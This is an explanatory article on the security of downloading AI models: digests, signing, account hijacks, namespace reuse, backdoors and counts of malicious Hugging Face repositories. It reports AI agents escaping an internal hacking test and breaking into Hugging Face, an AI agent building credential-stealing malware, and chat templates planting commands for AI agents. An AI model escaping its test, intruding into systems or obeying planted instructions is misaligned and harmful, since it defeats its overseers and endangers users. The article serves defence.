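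The argument against custom code is that most users can't tell whether it is safe. Reading the files takes time and skill, the publisher can change them afterwards, and running malicious code by mistake gives a stranger the server's full permissions. A hub with two million models can't review them all by hand either. None of the five platforms in the study isolates custom code while a model loads, so the operator has to provide any isolation.

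For a production server, refusing custom code is the better default. More than 98 per cent of Hugging Face repositories had none, although the exceptions include new models that people particularly want. Once a library's developers add an architecture to their own code, users no longer need the publisher's version. Many people in the discussions Siddiq and colleagues read asked for this. This gives the developers more work and delays new models, but one group then reviews and maintains the code for everyone.

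A research laboratory that does not want to wait can copy the repository at one commit, read the code, check what else the code downloads, and load the copy in an isolated process without passwords or cloud credentials. It should allow the code to run for that model only, because a server-wide setting would also cover the next model someone installs. It also needs to know where the server reads the setting from. If a downloaded model configuration can turn on `trust_remote_code`, the publisher can enable its own code without the operator's consent.

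## Why is it hard to know that a download is the model it claims to be?

An operator can refuse custom code, pin every version and still install the wrong model. Someone who asks whether a download is really a particular model usually wants to know four things:

- Are these the bytes that the publisher posted?
- Is the publisher who the name suggests?
- Has the content changed since someone reviewed it?
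- Is the model harmless?

A download can pass one check and still fail another. A stranger can publish a malicious model under a familiar name, and the server will receive exactly the bytes the stranger posted. The genuine publisher can replace a reviewed model with a version that no outsider has examined. A publisher can also unknowingly release a harmful model, for example if someone tampered with the training data.

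| Check | Bytes the publisher posted? | Right publisher? | Unchanged since review? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest from the same configuration as the address | Only if the configuration's author is trustworthy | No | Only if the operator kept the reviewed configuration | No |
| Digest from the publisher's own website | Yes | Yes, if the website is genuine | No | No |
| Digest or commit that the operator recorded at review | No | No | Yes | No |
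| Signature from the expected signer | Yes | Yes, if the operator knows whom to expect | No | No |
| Scan for malicious code | No | No | No | In part |
| Tests of the model's answers | No | No | No | In part |

### When one person chose the address and the digest

Suppose an administrator finds a model configuration on a forum, and it contains these lines:

```yaml
download_files:
  - filename: assistant.gguf
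    uri: https://models.example/assistant.gguf
    sha256: <digest of the file>
```

The server computes the downloaded file's digest and compares it with the one in the configuration. A match shows only that the server received the file that whoever wrote the configuration chose, because that person supplied both the address and the digest. If they chose a malicious file, it would also pass the check.

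The administrator can learn more by computing the digest of the downloaded file and comparing it with one on the publisher's own website:

```sh
sha256sum /models/assistant.gguf
```

The two comparisons give different results in the cases that matter most:

| What happened | Digest in the configuration | Digest on the publisher's website |
|---|---|---|
| The connection damaged the file | Mismatch | Mismatch |
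| Someone replaced the file after the author wrote the configuration | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| The configuration's author chose a malicious file | Match | Mismatch |
| The publisher posted a malicious file | Match | Match |

Checking a download against a digest on a website helps only if the attacker can't change that digest. A digest shown next to the file on a hub is a poor choice, because someone who takes over the publisher's account can upload a new file, and the page will then show the new file's digest.

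The original publisher often has no digest for the file being downloaded, because many people run quantized copies that third parties make from the original weights. These copies contain different bytes, so the original publisher's digest can't match them. The operator has to trust whoever made the copy, or download the original and quantize it themselves.

### A familiar name on the wrong account

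A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. No two accounts can have the same name at the same time, but any account can publish a model called `Translator_v1`. The name that a model server shows its users is even weaker evidence of which model it is running. For example, LocalAI lets a caller install any model as `gpt-3.5-turbo`.

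In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An account called Open-OSS then published a repository named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The security company HiddenLayer identified the repository as malicious on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

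The attackers had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. They made one change to the instructions, telling users to copy the repository and run a script. The script first produced fake training output to appear to be loading a model. It then called a function whose name suggested a digest check. On Windows, the function downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error.

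The script checked an address outside Hugging Face to find out what to run, so the attackers could switch to a new malicious program without changing the repository. Even a user who had pinned the repository to one commit would have received the new program.

The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern.

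This is strong evidence that the likes were fake. HiddenLayer published no similar analysis of the downloads, although an average of nearly four per second would be remarkable for a new repository from an unknown account. Infosecurity Magazine repeats HiddenLayer's figures, so its article is not independent confirmation. The number of people who ran the script is unknown and cannot be estimated from the download count.

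Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another account, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. These repositories used names from well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek and contained a nearly identical script. Hugging Face removed the fake privacy filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

The attackers spelled the model's name correctly but published their files from Open-OSS, an account unrelated to OpenAI. HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, although that term usually means registering a misspelled version of a known name. A tool that looks for misspellings would have missed the attack, and a digest check would have passed because users received exactly the files that Open-OSS had posted.

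The safest way to find the right account is to follow the link to the hub from the publisher's own website. A link from the hub to the publisher's website is not evidence that the account is genuine, because anyone can add one. Popularity is also no reason to trust a model, since an attacker with enough accounts can fake it.

### A genuine name with a new owner

An account name can pass to a new owner, so checking it once isn't enough. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can then register its name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, describes how attackers could use such names.

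A company that buys another might move the acquired company's models to its own account and then delete the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so programs that use the old names keep working and users get no warning. If an attacker then registers the old account and uploads a model with the old name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's model. If the owner had deleted the account without moving the models, the programs would have stopped working and users would have had a reason to investigate.

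Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed the models, the code ran and gave them access to the environment hosting each one. On Google's service, this was a container with limited access. On Microsoft's, they gained the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint, which they describe as a first foothold in a customer's cloud environment. They removed the code after each test.

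Vertex AI showed a green tick next to such models. The tick meant Google had verified that the model could run on its service, but a customer could easily have mistaken it for approval of the publisher. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment.

The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names an attacker could register. Some of these references were in default settings and example notebooks, where a developer might not think to look. The number of projects indicates how widespread the exposure is, and the tests show that the method works, but neither is evidence that criminals have used it. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) had already listed registering abandoned names as one way to exploit a respected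 organisation's reputation.

An operator can check an old model name by asking the hub for the model's page without following redirects:

```sh
curl -s -o /dev/null -w "%{http_code}\n" "<address of the model's page>"
```

A 307 response means that the model has moved, and the operator should switch to the new name after checking who owns it. A 404 response means that the page no longer exists. A 200 response means that the page exists, but it may belong to the original owner or to someone who has since registered the name.

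Pinning protects against a new owner because Git, which stores the repository's versions, computes each commit's identifier from its contents. The new owner can't give different files the old identifier. If the old commit no longer exists, the download fails, which is safe but may stop a server from starting. Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend that operators of sensitive systems scan the model and then keep their own copy.

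### A genuine owner with a new version

The files can also change while the name and owner stay the same. Most changes are legitimate, such as a corrected chat template or better weights, but a review done before a change doesn't cover the new files.

Pinning solves this only if the operator pins the commit they reviewed. If they review the model on the website and let the server pin the newest commit later, the publisher may have changed the model in between. The operator should copy the commit identifier first, review the files at that commit and put the same identifier in the configuration.

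However, a pinned model receives no corrections. Someone has to look at new versions from time to time and decide whether to move the pin, which means repeating at least part of the review.

### The hub as a point of trust

Even with an encrypted connection, the operator relies on the hub to return the right files for a model's name and to keep strangers out of publishers' accounts. Zhao and colleagues list leaked access tokens among the ways attackers gain trust on hubs.

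*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, in The Straits Times, reports that a researcher found that AI agents from OpenAI had hijacked two Hugging Face users' accounts in May 2026. The agents used the accounts to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that in July 2026 its models escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to find the test's solutions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises Hugging Face's later technical timeline, adds that the OpenAI models had obtained write permissions, although Hugging Face found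 no unauthorized change in its released software.

An operator who recorded the digests of their models before July could download the same versions again and check for changes themselves. Everyone else has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation, which found no evidence of tampering. That finding is reassuring, but its reliability depends on how complete the logs were and how thoroughly the investigators examined a site with millions of repositories.

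Some hubs also process models, for instance by converting them to another format. Conversion changes the bytes, so the publisher's digest no longer matches and the user has to trust the conversion as well. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a changed model as a new one that needs its own signature. Whoever converts the model can then state which original they started from.

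### How model signing works

A publisher can make users less dependent on the hub by signing a model before uploading it. LocalAI can already check signatures on its backends, and model signing applies the same idea to weights and the files that come with them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presented the signing format as a standard that other tools could use.

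Signing and checking a model work as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes the digest of every file in the model and puts the digests in a list, called a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the signer with the one the user expects.
4. It computes the digests of the files on the user's disk and compares them with the manifest. If any digest differs, the check fails.

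One signature for the whole model is safer than one for each file. If a publisher signed the files separately, an attacker could combine genuine weights from the newest version with a genuine but flawed configuration from an older one, and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI also points out that users would have to fetch and check more signatures, which gives them more chances to miss one.

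A careful verifier should also refuse to load files that the manifest does not list. One of the Diffusers attacks needed only an extra Python file in the repository, and that file could sit next to correctly signed weights. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject uploads with such extra files.

Checking a very large model takes time. At one gigabyte per second, computing the digest of a 27-gigabyte file takes about half a minute. The software can process several files at once and divide the largest into pieces. CoSAI recommends checking a model after the download and again just before the server loads it into memory, because someone may have changed the files on disk since the first check.

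The format accepts several kinds of signing key, including a company's own certificates and Sigstore, the keyless system that LocalAI uses. With Sigstore, the check in Maruseac and colleagues' introduction looks roughly like this:

```sh
model_signing verify /models/example \
  --signature example.sig \
  --identity "<expected signer>" \
  --identity_provider "<service that confirms the signer's identity>"
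```

To check a signature, the user has to learn the expected signer's identity from a reliable source. The people behind the fake privacy filter could have validly signed it under their own identity, and the check would have succeeded for a user who copied the signer's name from the repository's description. If the user had instead obtained OpenAI's signing identity from OpenAI, the check would have failed.

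### Who signs, and who supplies the certificate?

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Under its instructions, users download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking the signature from the NGC service. An attacker who controlled the service could replace all three and the check would still succeed, just as it would if an attacker controlled a configuration that supplies both the address and the digest. Users can avoid this by saving the certificate, confirming it through another channel and using the saved copy to check later downloads.

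NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy. They still have to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right model from Meta and described any changes accurately.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different arrangement that Google's hub Kaggle has tried. When a publisher uploads a model, Kaggle automatically signs it in the name of the uploader's account, and Sigstore's public log records the signing. Publishers don't have to learn anything new, which matters because many would never sign a model by hand.

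The signature in this system identifies the account that uploaded the model, so users still have to find out whether the account belongs to Meta. Someone who has taken over Meta's account can also upload a model and receive a valid signature. OpenSSF's claim that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor is therefore too strong.

CoSAI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model. This is true if the publisher signs the model before uploading it to the hub and users learn the publisher's identity from a source other than the hub. If the hub does the signing, an attacker inside it might be able to sign altered files too. The public log would record the forged signature, but the publisher would have to be watching the log to notice it.

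Signing on the publisher's own machines is therefore the better protection, and CoSAI advises doing it as early as possible, since an insider could change a model between training and publication. Automatic signing by the hub is still useful because it lets users detect changes made after the upload, including changes on their own disks, and it will probably cover far more models.

Neither arrangement covers much of what people download. HiddenLayer names NGC and Kaggle as the major hubs adopting the standard. By Zhao and colleagues' count, the two together had fewer than 7,000 models in July 2024, while Hugging Face had about 752,000. The numbers have changed since then, but most operators who look for a signature on a model from a hub will probably find none.

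### Why a signed model can still be harmful

A signature shows who approved a model, but not whether they examined it or told the truth about it. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's digest, how it was made, and its properties, such as a test score. A publisher can sign all three. If the score is false, the signature is still valid, but it shows only who made the false claim. CoSAI accepts this and expects users to stop trusting signers who turn out to be wrong.

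The hardest case is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives the desired answers, so an attacker who can add examples to the training data can also teach it an unwanted answer. For example, a model that writes computer programs might leave a security hole in the code it writes for users who mention a certain company, but produce sound code for everyone else.

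This model would pass every check of its origin. The publisher posted these bytes, the account is genuine, the commit is the one the operator reviewed, and the signature is valid. The weights can be in the safetensors format and contain no code, so a malware scanner would find nothing. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang assign backdoors to the training stages of a model's life cycle and signed files to the later packaging stage. A signature applied at packaging therefore protects the backdoor from alteration along with the rest of the model.

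Testing the model's answers may not reveal the backdoor either. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than 30 years. A real search might be easier, because testers can start with likely triggers and the model may also react to inputs that resemble the actual one. But a tester who finds nothing can't conclude that the model has no backdoor.

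Signed records of how a publisher made the model can help once someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, even though they can't detect the backdoor. Operators can then use the records to find the models trained on that dataset, and any models that other publishers built from those. This works only if every publisher involved kept and signed an accurate record.

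## How often are these weaknesses used in real attacks?

Security companies have begun to count attacks through downloads, archives and custom code, which leave more traces than backdoors in models. Nobody knows how many published models contain a backdoor.

News reports often mix three kinds of evidence. A researcher can prove that a flaw works by attacking their own machine, and an internet scan can count the servers on which a stranger could try it. Only traces on a victim's machine, or a recording of the attack as it happens, show that someone has attacked another person's server.

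### How many servers can strangers reach?

The security company Rapid7 scanned the internet for open AI servers on 10 November 2026 and found 7,675 Ollama servers that anyone could reach, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Ollama itself requires no login, so strangers can use, install, copy or create models on these servers.

Other companies report much larger numbers. The VPN provider Mysterium counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (Paganini, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, 2026). Censys, which scans the whole internet, counted 267,915 addresses with AI-related software in July 2026, up 63 per cent from 164,088 nine months earlier (Help Net Security, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, 2026).

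| Who scanned | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | 2024 | Ollama servers open to the internet | More than 1,000 |
| Censys | July 2026 | Internet addresses running any of 44 AI-related products | 267,915 |
| Mysterium | Published September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Ollama servers open to the internet | 7,675 |

Censys's total is about 35 times Rapid7's, mainly because it covers far more software. It includes 113,926 hosts running n8n, which is an automation tool, not a model server. The other 43 products account for about 154,000 hosts and include AI agents and other tools as well as model servers. Rapid7's figure is the most useful one here because it covers a single model server with a known weakness that lets strangers tell it what to download.

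Mysterium also found that only 2 per cent of the endpoints in its study used HTTP authentication, which requires a login before the web server answers. Some of the others may have had a login inside the application, so the share that would have let a stranger install a model may be lower than 98 per cent. Mysterium sells a product for private connections, so it benefits from alarming numbers.

Even studies of the same software can disagree about where servers are. SentinelOne and Censys observed open Ollama servers for 293 days and found about 30 per cent in China and 20 per cent in the United States, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Rapid7's scan found the most in Germany (17 per cent), followed by China (15 per cent) and the United States (14 per cent). A study that lasts most of a year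 includes servers that were online for only a few days, most of which a one-day scan misses. The companies may also have identified Ollama in different ways.

These totals don't measure how many servers have a particular flaw, since that depends on the version each one runs. Censys's figures for other software suggest that old versions stay in use for a long time. Owners of exposed Jenkins servers, which build and test programs, upgraded at a rate of 5 to 9 per cent a month, and announcements of new flaws made little difference. If model servers followed the same pattern, between a third and a half of them would still be running the old version a year after a fix.

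### What decoy servers recorded

A honeypot is a decoy server put online to record attacks. It has no real users, so every request comes from someone scanning, testing or attacking it.

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* covers 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. This total is not a count of attacks on Ollama, because 80,469 of the sessions (88 per cent) came from two addresses over eleven days. Whoever controlled them sent harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to see which models answered. They were not abusing model downloads, and GreyNoise thinks they were looking for badly configured servers that would give them free access to paid AI services.

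In a smaller campaign, someone did abuse Ollama's model-pull function, which downloads a model from a registry. They asked the decoys to download from a monitored address. If a server contacted that address, the sender knew it would follow a stranger's instructions. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries and peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. The campaign also targeted software that handles text messages, so the session count may include requests unrelated to Ollama.

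GreyNoise concluded that the people behind this campaign were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for rewards. The campaign relied on a public service that researchers commonly use to test for SSRF, and 99 per cent of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint.

Zenity Labs saw a few dozen similar requests on its own decoys, from three addresses, between 24 March and 11 April 2026 (*Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*). The flaw, CVE-2026-5530, affects Ollama up to version 0.18.1. Ollama's developers had not released a fix when Zenity Labs published its findings.

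Zenity Labs doubts that ordinary bug hunters sent the requests, because several security services had flagged the addresses as malicious. But one address was an exit from Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Everyone using that exit shares the address, so its bad reputation reveals little about who sent these requests. GreyNoise's explanation fits the evidence at least as well. Zenity Labs calls the activity reconnaissance and "not yet exploitation", which is more modest than the title of its report.

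Both companies used decoys that imitate Ollama, so their results contain no evidence about attacks on LocalAI or TorchServe.

### Traces on real servers

Rapid7 found stronger evidence in the lists of installed models, which anyone can request from an open Ollama server. On 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8 per cent), the lists contained names that suggested outsiders were involved.

Rapid7 found models named with markers such as `zzvitals-beacon` on 3,091 servers, and some markers included the server's own internet address. An owner has little reason to name a model this way, but a stranger testing thousands of servers might do so to keep track of them. Rapid7 also counted 1,817 servers with models from a bare IP address, meaning a numerical address instead of the name of a known registry. The two groups add up to 4,908, but Rapid7's total is 4,209, so at least 699 servers had both kinds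 of trace.

The 1,817 servers are the most relevant to supply-chain attacks because a model in a server's list suggests that the server completed a download, while a decoy records only that someone requested one. Nearly a quarter of the open servers had apparently fetched a model from an address not linked to any established name.

Rapid7 inferred all this from names, which Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* describes as traces that Rapid7 interpreted as evidence of unauthorised activity. Some owners may run a private registry without giving it a name. The lists also don't show whether a model was harmful or whether it put files outside Ollama's storage folder. A tester who wanted to prove that a server was vulnerable could have left the same trace as a criminal.

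Owners can look at their own list with one command, which changes nothing:

```sh
ollama list
```

An unfamiliar model in the server's list of installed models, or a model name that contains an IP address, is a reason to investigate who has had access to the server. A list with neither is weaker evidence that no intruder has had access, because anyone who can install a model can also delete it.

### A botnet on AI servers

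Criminals have broken into model servers, though not necessarily through downloads. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes malware called PoeLLM, which has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026 and uses them to mine cryptocurrency and find new victims. Black Lotus Labs, the research team that discovered it, believes most victims were running vulnerable versions of AI software such as Ollama and LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many different models.

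The attackers probably entered LiteLLM servers through a flaw that let them run commands (CVE-2026-42271). LiteLLM's developers fixed it in April, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, the researchers did not explain how the attackers entered Ollama servers. The campaign is therefore good evidence that criminals want these machines, whose graphics processors are useful for mining, but not that they used Ollama's model-pull function or the Probllama flaw.

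### Why similar flaws have different scores

Operators who cannot fix everything at once often start with the flaws that have the highest severity scores. But flaws that work in much the same way can have very different scores. The archive flaw that allowed attackers to overwrite LocalAI's backends (CVE-2024-6868) has two published scores, 8.1 and 9.8. TorchServe's archive flaw (CVE-2023-48299) also let an archive write outside its folder, but its score is only 5.3.

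The usual scoring system, CVSS, adds one value for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and another for the damage a successful attack would do. If an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without a login, special conditions or help from a user, the first value is about 3.9. Serious losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability add 5.9, for a score of 9.8 after rounding. A minor loss of integrity alone adds only 1.4, for a score of 5.3.

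The scorers presumably judged TorchServe's flaw that way, and there is a case for doing so, because TorchServe runs the code in an archive anyway. LocalAI's archives, by contrast, were meant to contain data, and its flaw let an attacker turn that data into a running program. Still, 5.3 seems too low for TorchServe's flaw, which lets an attacker place files anywhere the server has permission to write.

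The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, which CVSS doesn't measure. The EPSS estimate is low for CVE-2024-6868, despite its high severity scores, and high for Probllama.

This probably has several causes. Ollama is very widely used, and thousands of its servers are open to the internet on a predictable port. Wiz's detailed account of Probllama also attracted attention. An attacker can try Probllama on any open server with an old version, whereas the LocalAI attack also needs someone to load a model that uses the replaced backend.

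EPSS estimates depend partly on what people can observe, because the model is trained on recorded attempts. A researcher's test can look like a criminal's attempt in those records. Several groups of decoys are set up to detect attacks on Ollama, so attempts against it are likely to be noticed, while an attack on a less popular server may leave no public record. A low estimate is therefore a reason to fix other flaws first, but not to leave this one unfixed, particularly on a server that strangers can reach.

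Confirmed exploitation is a better guide than either score, although it comes only after somebody has been attacked. Censys found that owners of Cleo MFT, a file-transfer product, upgraded at a median rate of 1.9 per cent a month until CISA listed two of its flaws as exploited and a ransomware gang claimed attacks. By January 2025, 63 per cent of the Cleo servers still online had moved to a newer version.

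### Malicious models on hubs

In 2024, researchers at the security company JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024). The same year, Zhao and colleagues ran their own detection system on a copy of Hugging Face for over three months. It scanned more than 705,000 models for dangerous code and flagged 91 as malicious.

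Demonstrations are often hard to distinguish from attacks. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that went unnoticed for more than eight months. They looked like tests of a new technique, and there were signs that researchers had made them. But they gave whoever controlled them remote access to the user's machine, which a demonstration does not need. It is reasonable to count them as attacks, because anyone who loaded one faced the same danger whatever its maker intended.

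#### The scan of November 2026

In the widest search so far, on 26 November 2026, a researcher known as Root0ne scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face through a project called Malspark and found five malicious ones (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

All five repositories contained GGUF models. Two came from an account called Mir2k and had a Windows program hidden after the end of the weights. Programs that run GGUF models never read that part of the file, so the models still worked. The attacker had also changed the chat templates in these two repositories, which made the models begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program. The program could steal passwords and record what the user typed.

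*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that users had to run the command themselves to be infected. Loading the model or chatting with it did not infect anyone. A model server that only returns text would have passed the command on without executing it.

The other three repositories came from an account called timdedid and had no hidden program. Their templates inserted false instructions for AI agents that can run commands on a computer. An agent that obeyed would download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

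Malspark also released gguf-radar, a tool that checks GGUF files for extra data after the weights and for suspicious instructions in the chat template. According to 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, it can do this without downloading the whole file, which helps explain how one researcher could examine 2.56 petabytes of GGUF weights.

These checks suit GGUF files, which only 226,310 of the repositories contained. Five malicious repositories is about one in 45,000 of those. Dividing by all 3.27 million repositories gives one in 655,000, but that rate would be misleading unless Malspark searched the other formats just as thoroughly. Checks of this kind would not detect a malicious Python file or a backdoor in the weights, so it is safer to read the five as a count of attacks this scan could recognise than as a count of all malicious models on Hugging Face.

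Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November but did not add the commands to their templates until the 26th, so anyone who checked only the templates on the 25th would have found nothing wrong with them.

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled them. Faisal treats 2,428 as an upper limit on the number of affected users, since one person may download a model several times. But a copy of one timdedid model was also in Ollama's library, and Hugging Face's counter does not include downloads from there. The number of people who ran a malicious command is unknown, but probably much smaller than the number of downloads.

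### Fake Qwen2 models

The clearest attack on people who run model servers was a campaign that Malspark's GGUF checks were not designed to find. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The campaign began in September 2026. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known language model, and targeted people who run the model servers Xinference and GPUStack on machines with graphics processors.

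The attack needed no software flaw. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the attacker's code ran before the server loaded any weights. The most popular repository contained no model. Its code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, disguised it as part of Linux and restarted it if someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

The researchers found the first group of repositories because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. One later version could escape from a container and take over the host machine.

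The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from a single repository. Pluto Security warns that this is not the number of infected servers, and the attacker may have inflated it, as HiddenLayer suspected with the fake privacy filter. The cryptocurrency evidence is more convincing. The attacker's main wallet had received about 5,000 dollars, and the researchers saw nine machines, probably in one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

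So this campaign had victims, although the wallet doesn't show how many. It also shows that the low share of malicious repositories is only partly reassuring, because a single fake model can receive thousands of downloads and attackers choose names that people are likely to search for.

Someone had tried the same disguise earlier in the year. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a model from March 2026 that had 108 downloads in the three days before its discovery. The hub's scanners did not flag that model or the later campaign.

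### A credential stealer built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a campaign that it believes an AI agent built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how a new account published a fake version of a Llama model. If a user loaded it with `trust_remote_code` turned on, the model's code collected passwords and access keys from the server and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled.

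Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access keys and task list. JFrog used this information to identify the agent as ARTEX, an attack system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The person who directed it remains unidentified.

Five hours later, the account published a second fake model. It contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The code searched for model folders and for the settings of several databases, which suggests the attacker was targeting a particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

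This attempt was observed in practice, but as far as anyone knows, it did not succeed. The agent's mistake made it unusually easy to investigate, so the case doesn't show that attacks built by agents are generally this clumsy. Removing repositories one at a time is less useful for a hub when an agent can produce a new one within hours.

### Why even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms

A hub with millions of repositories and few malicious ones is a difficult place to use a scanner. Suppose that a scanner catches every malicious repository and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. If Hugging Face had exactly five malicious repositories on the day of Malspark's scan, the results would be:

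```text
false alarms          = (3,273,389 - 5) × 0.001  ≈ 3,273
true alarms           = 5
true share of alarms  = 5 / (5 + 3,273)          ≈ 0.15%
```

Only about one alarm in 656 would be true. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend 546 hours, or almost 14 working weeks, to find five repositories. The hub would also have new uploads to check every day. For half of the alarms to be true, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 1.5 in every million harmless repositories.

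Even if there were 50 malicious repositories instead of five, only about 1.5 per cent of alarms would be true.

This helps explain why hubs prefer scanners that look for known malware and clearly dangerous file formats. Such scanners raise fewer false alarms, but they miss code that is new or looks ordinary. According to Antipov, for example, they did not flag the harmful Python code in the fake Qwen2 models.

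An operator can more easily investigate every alarm, because someone who installs 20 models a year would expect only one false alarm from the same scanner every 50 years. An alarm may still be false, but checking it is much less trouble than running a stranger's malware.

A clean scan is much weaker evidence, because its value depends on how many malicious models the scanner misses. We can't estimate that rate from the known misses, because other researchers found those models and nobody has published a matching count of the malicious models that scanners caught.

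### Why the counts can't be compared

Besides Malspark, an anonymous project called *Canary* searched GGUF models on Hugging Face for malicious chat templates. It reports 24 in 185,000 models, about one in 7,700, nearly six times Malspark's rate for GGUF repositories. The difference does not mean that attacks became rarer between the two scans or that Malspark missed 19 cases.

The two projects may have used different definitions. *Canary* counts templates that secretly change a model's answers, even if they never cause code to run. A template that inserts a hidden advertisement might therefore count for *Canary* but not for someone looking for malware. *Canary* also claims no false positives. That is plausible, since one person can read 24 templates, but the count depends on what the reader considers malicious and doesn't cover templates that the tool missed.

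Other counts differ even more:

| Reported by | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faisal | Every public model repository on one day | Repositories with hidden programs or malicious templates | 5 |
| *Canary* | 185,000 GGUF models | Malicious templates | 24 |
| Antipov | One campaign over several weeks | Fake Qwen2 repositories | 31 |
| ThreatRoundup | One account on one day | Repositories used in the campaign | 13 |

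Of the 13 repositories in the last row, two were fake models made to steal credentials, nine were tests of how a program reads tokenizer files, and two were for storing stolen data. Counting only malicious models would therefore give two, rather than the 13 repositories the attacker used.

The count depends just as much on the definition of a malicious page. At the end of November, JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that normally host model demos) that led visitors to malware disguised as computer game cheats. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* adds that the attackers also created at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. In the same week, a headline could accurately report either five malicious repositories on Hugging Face or several thousand malicious pages. Very few of the pages would have had any effect on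 a model server.

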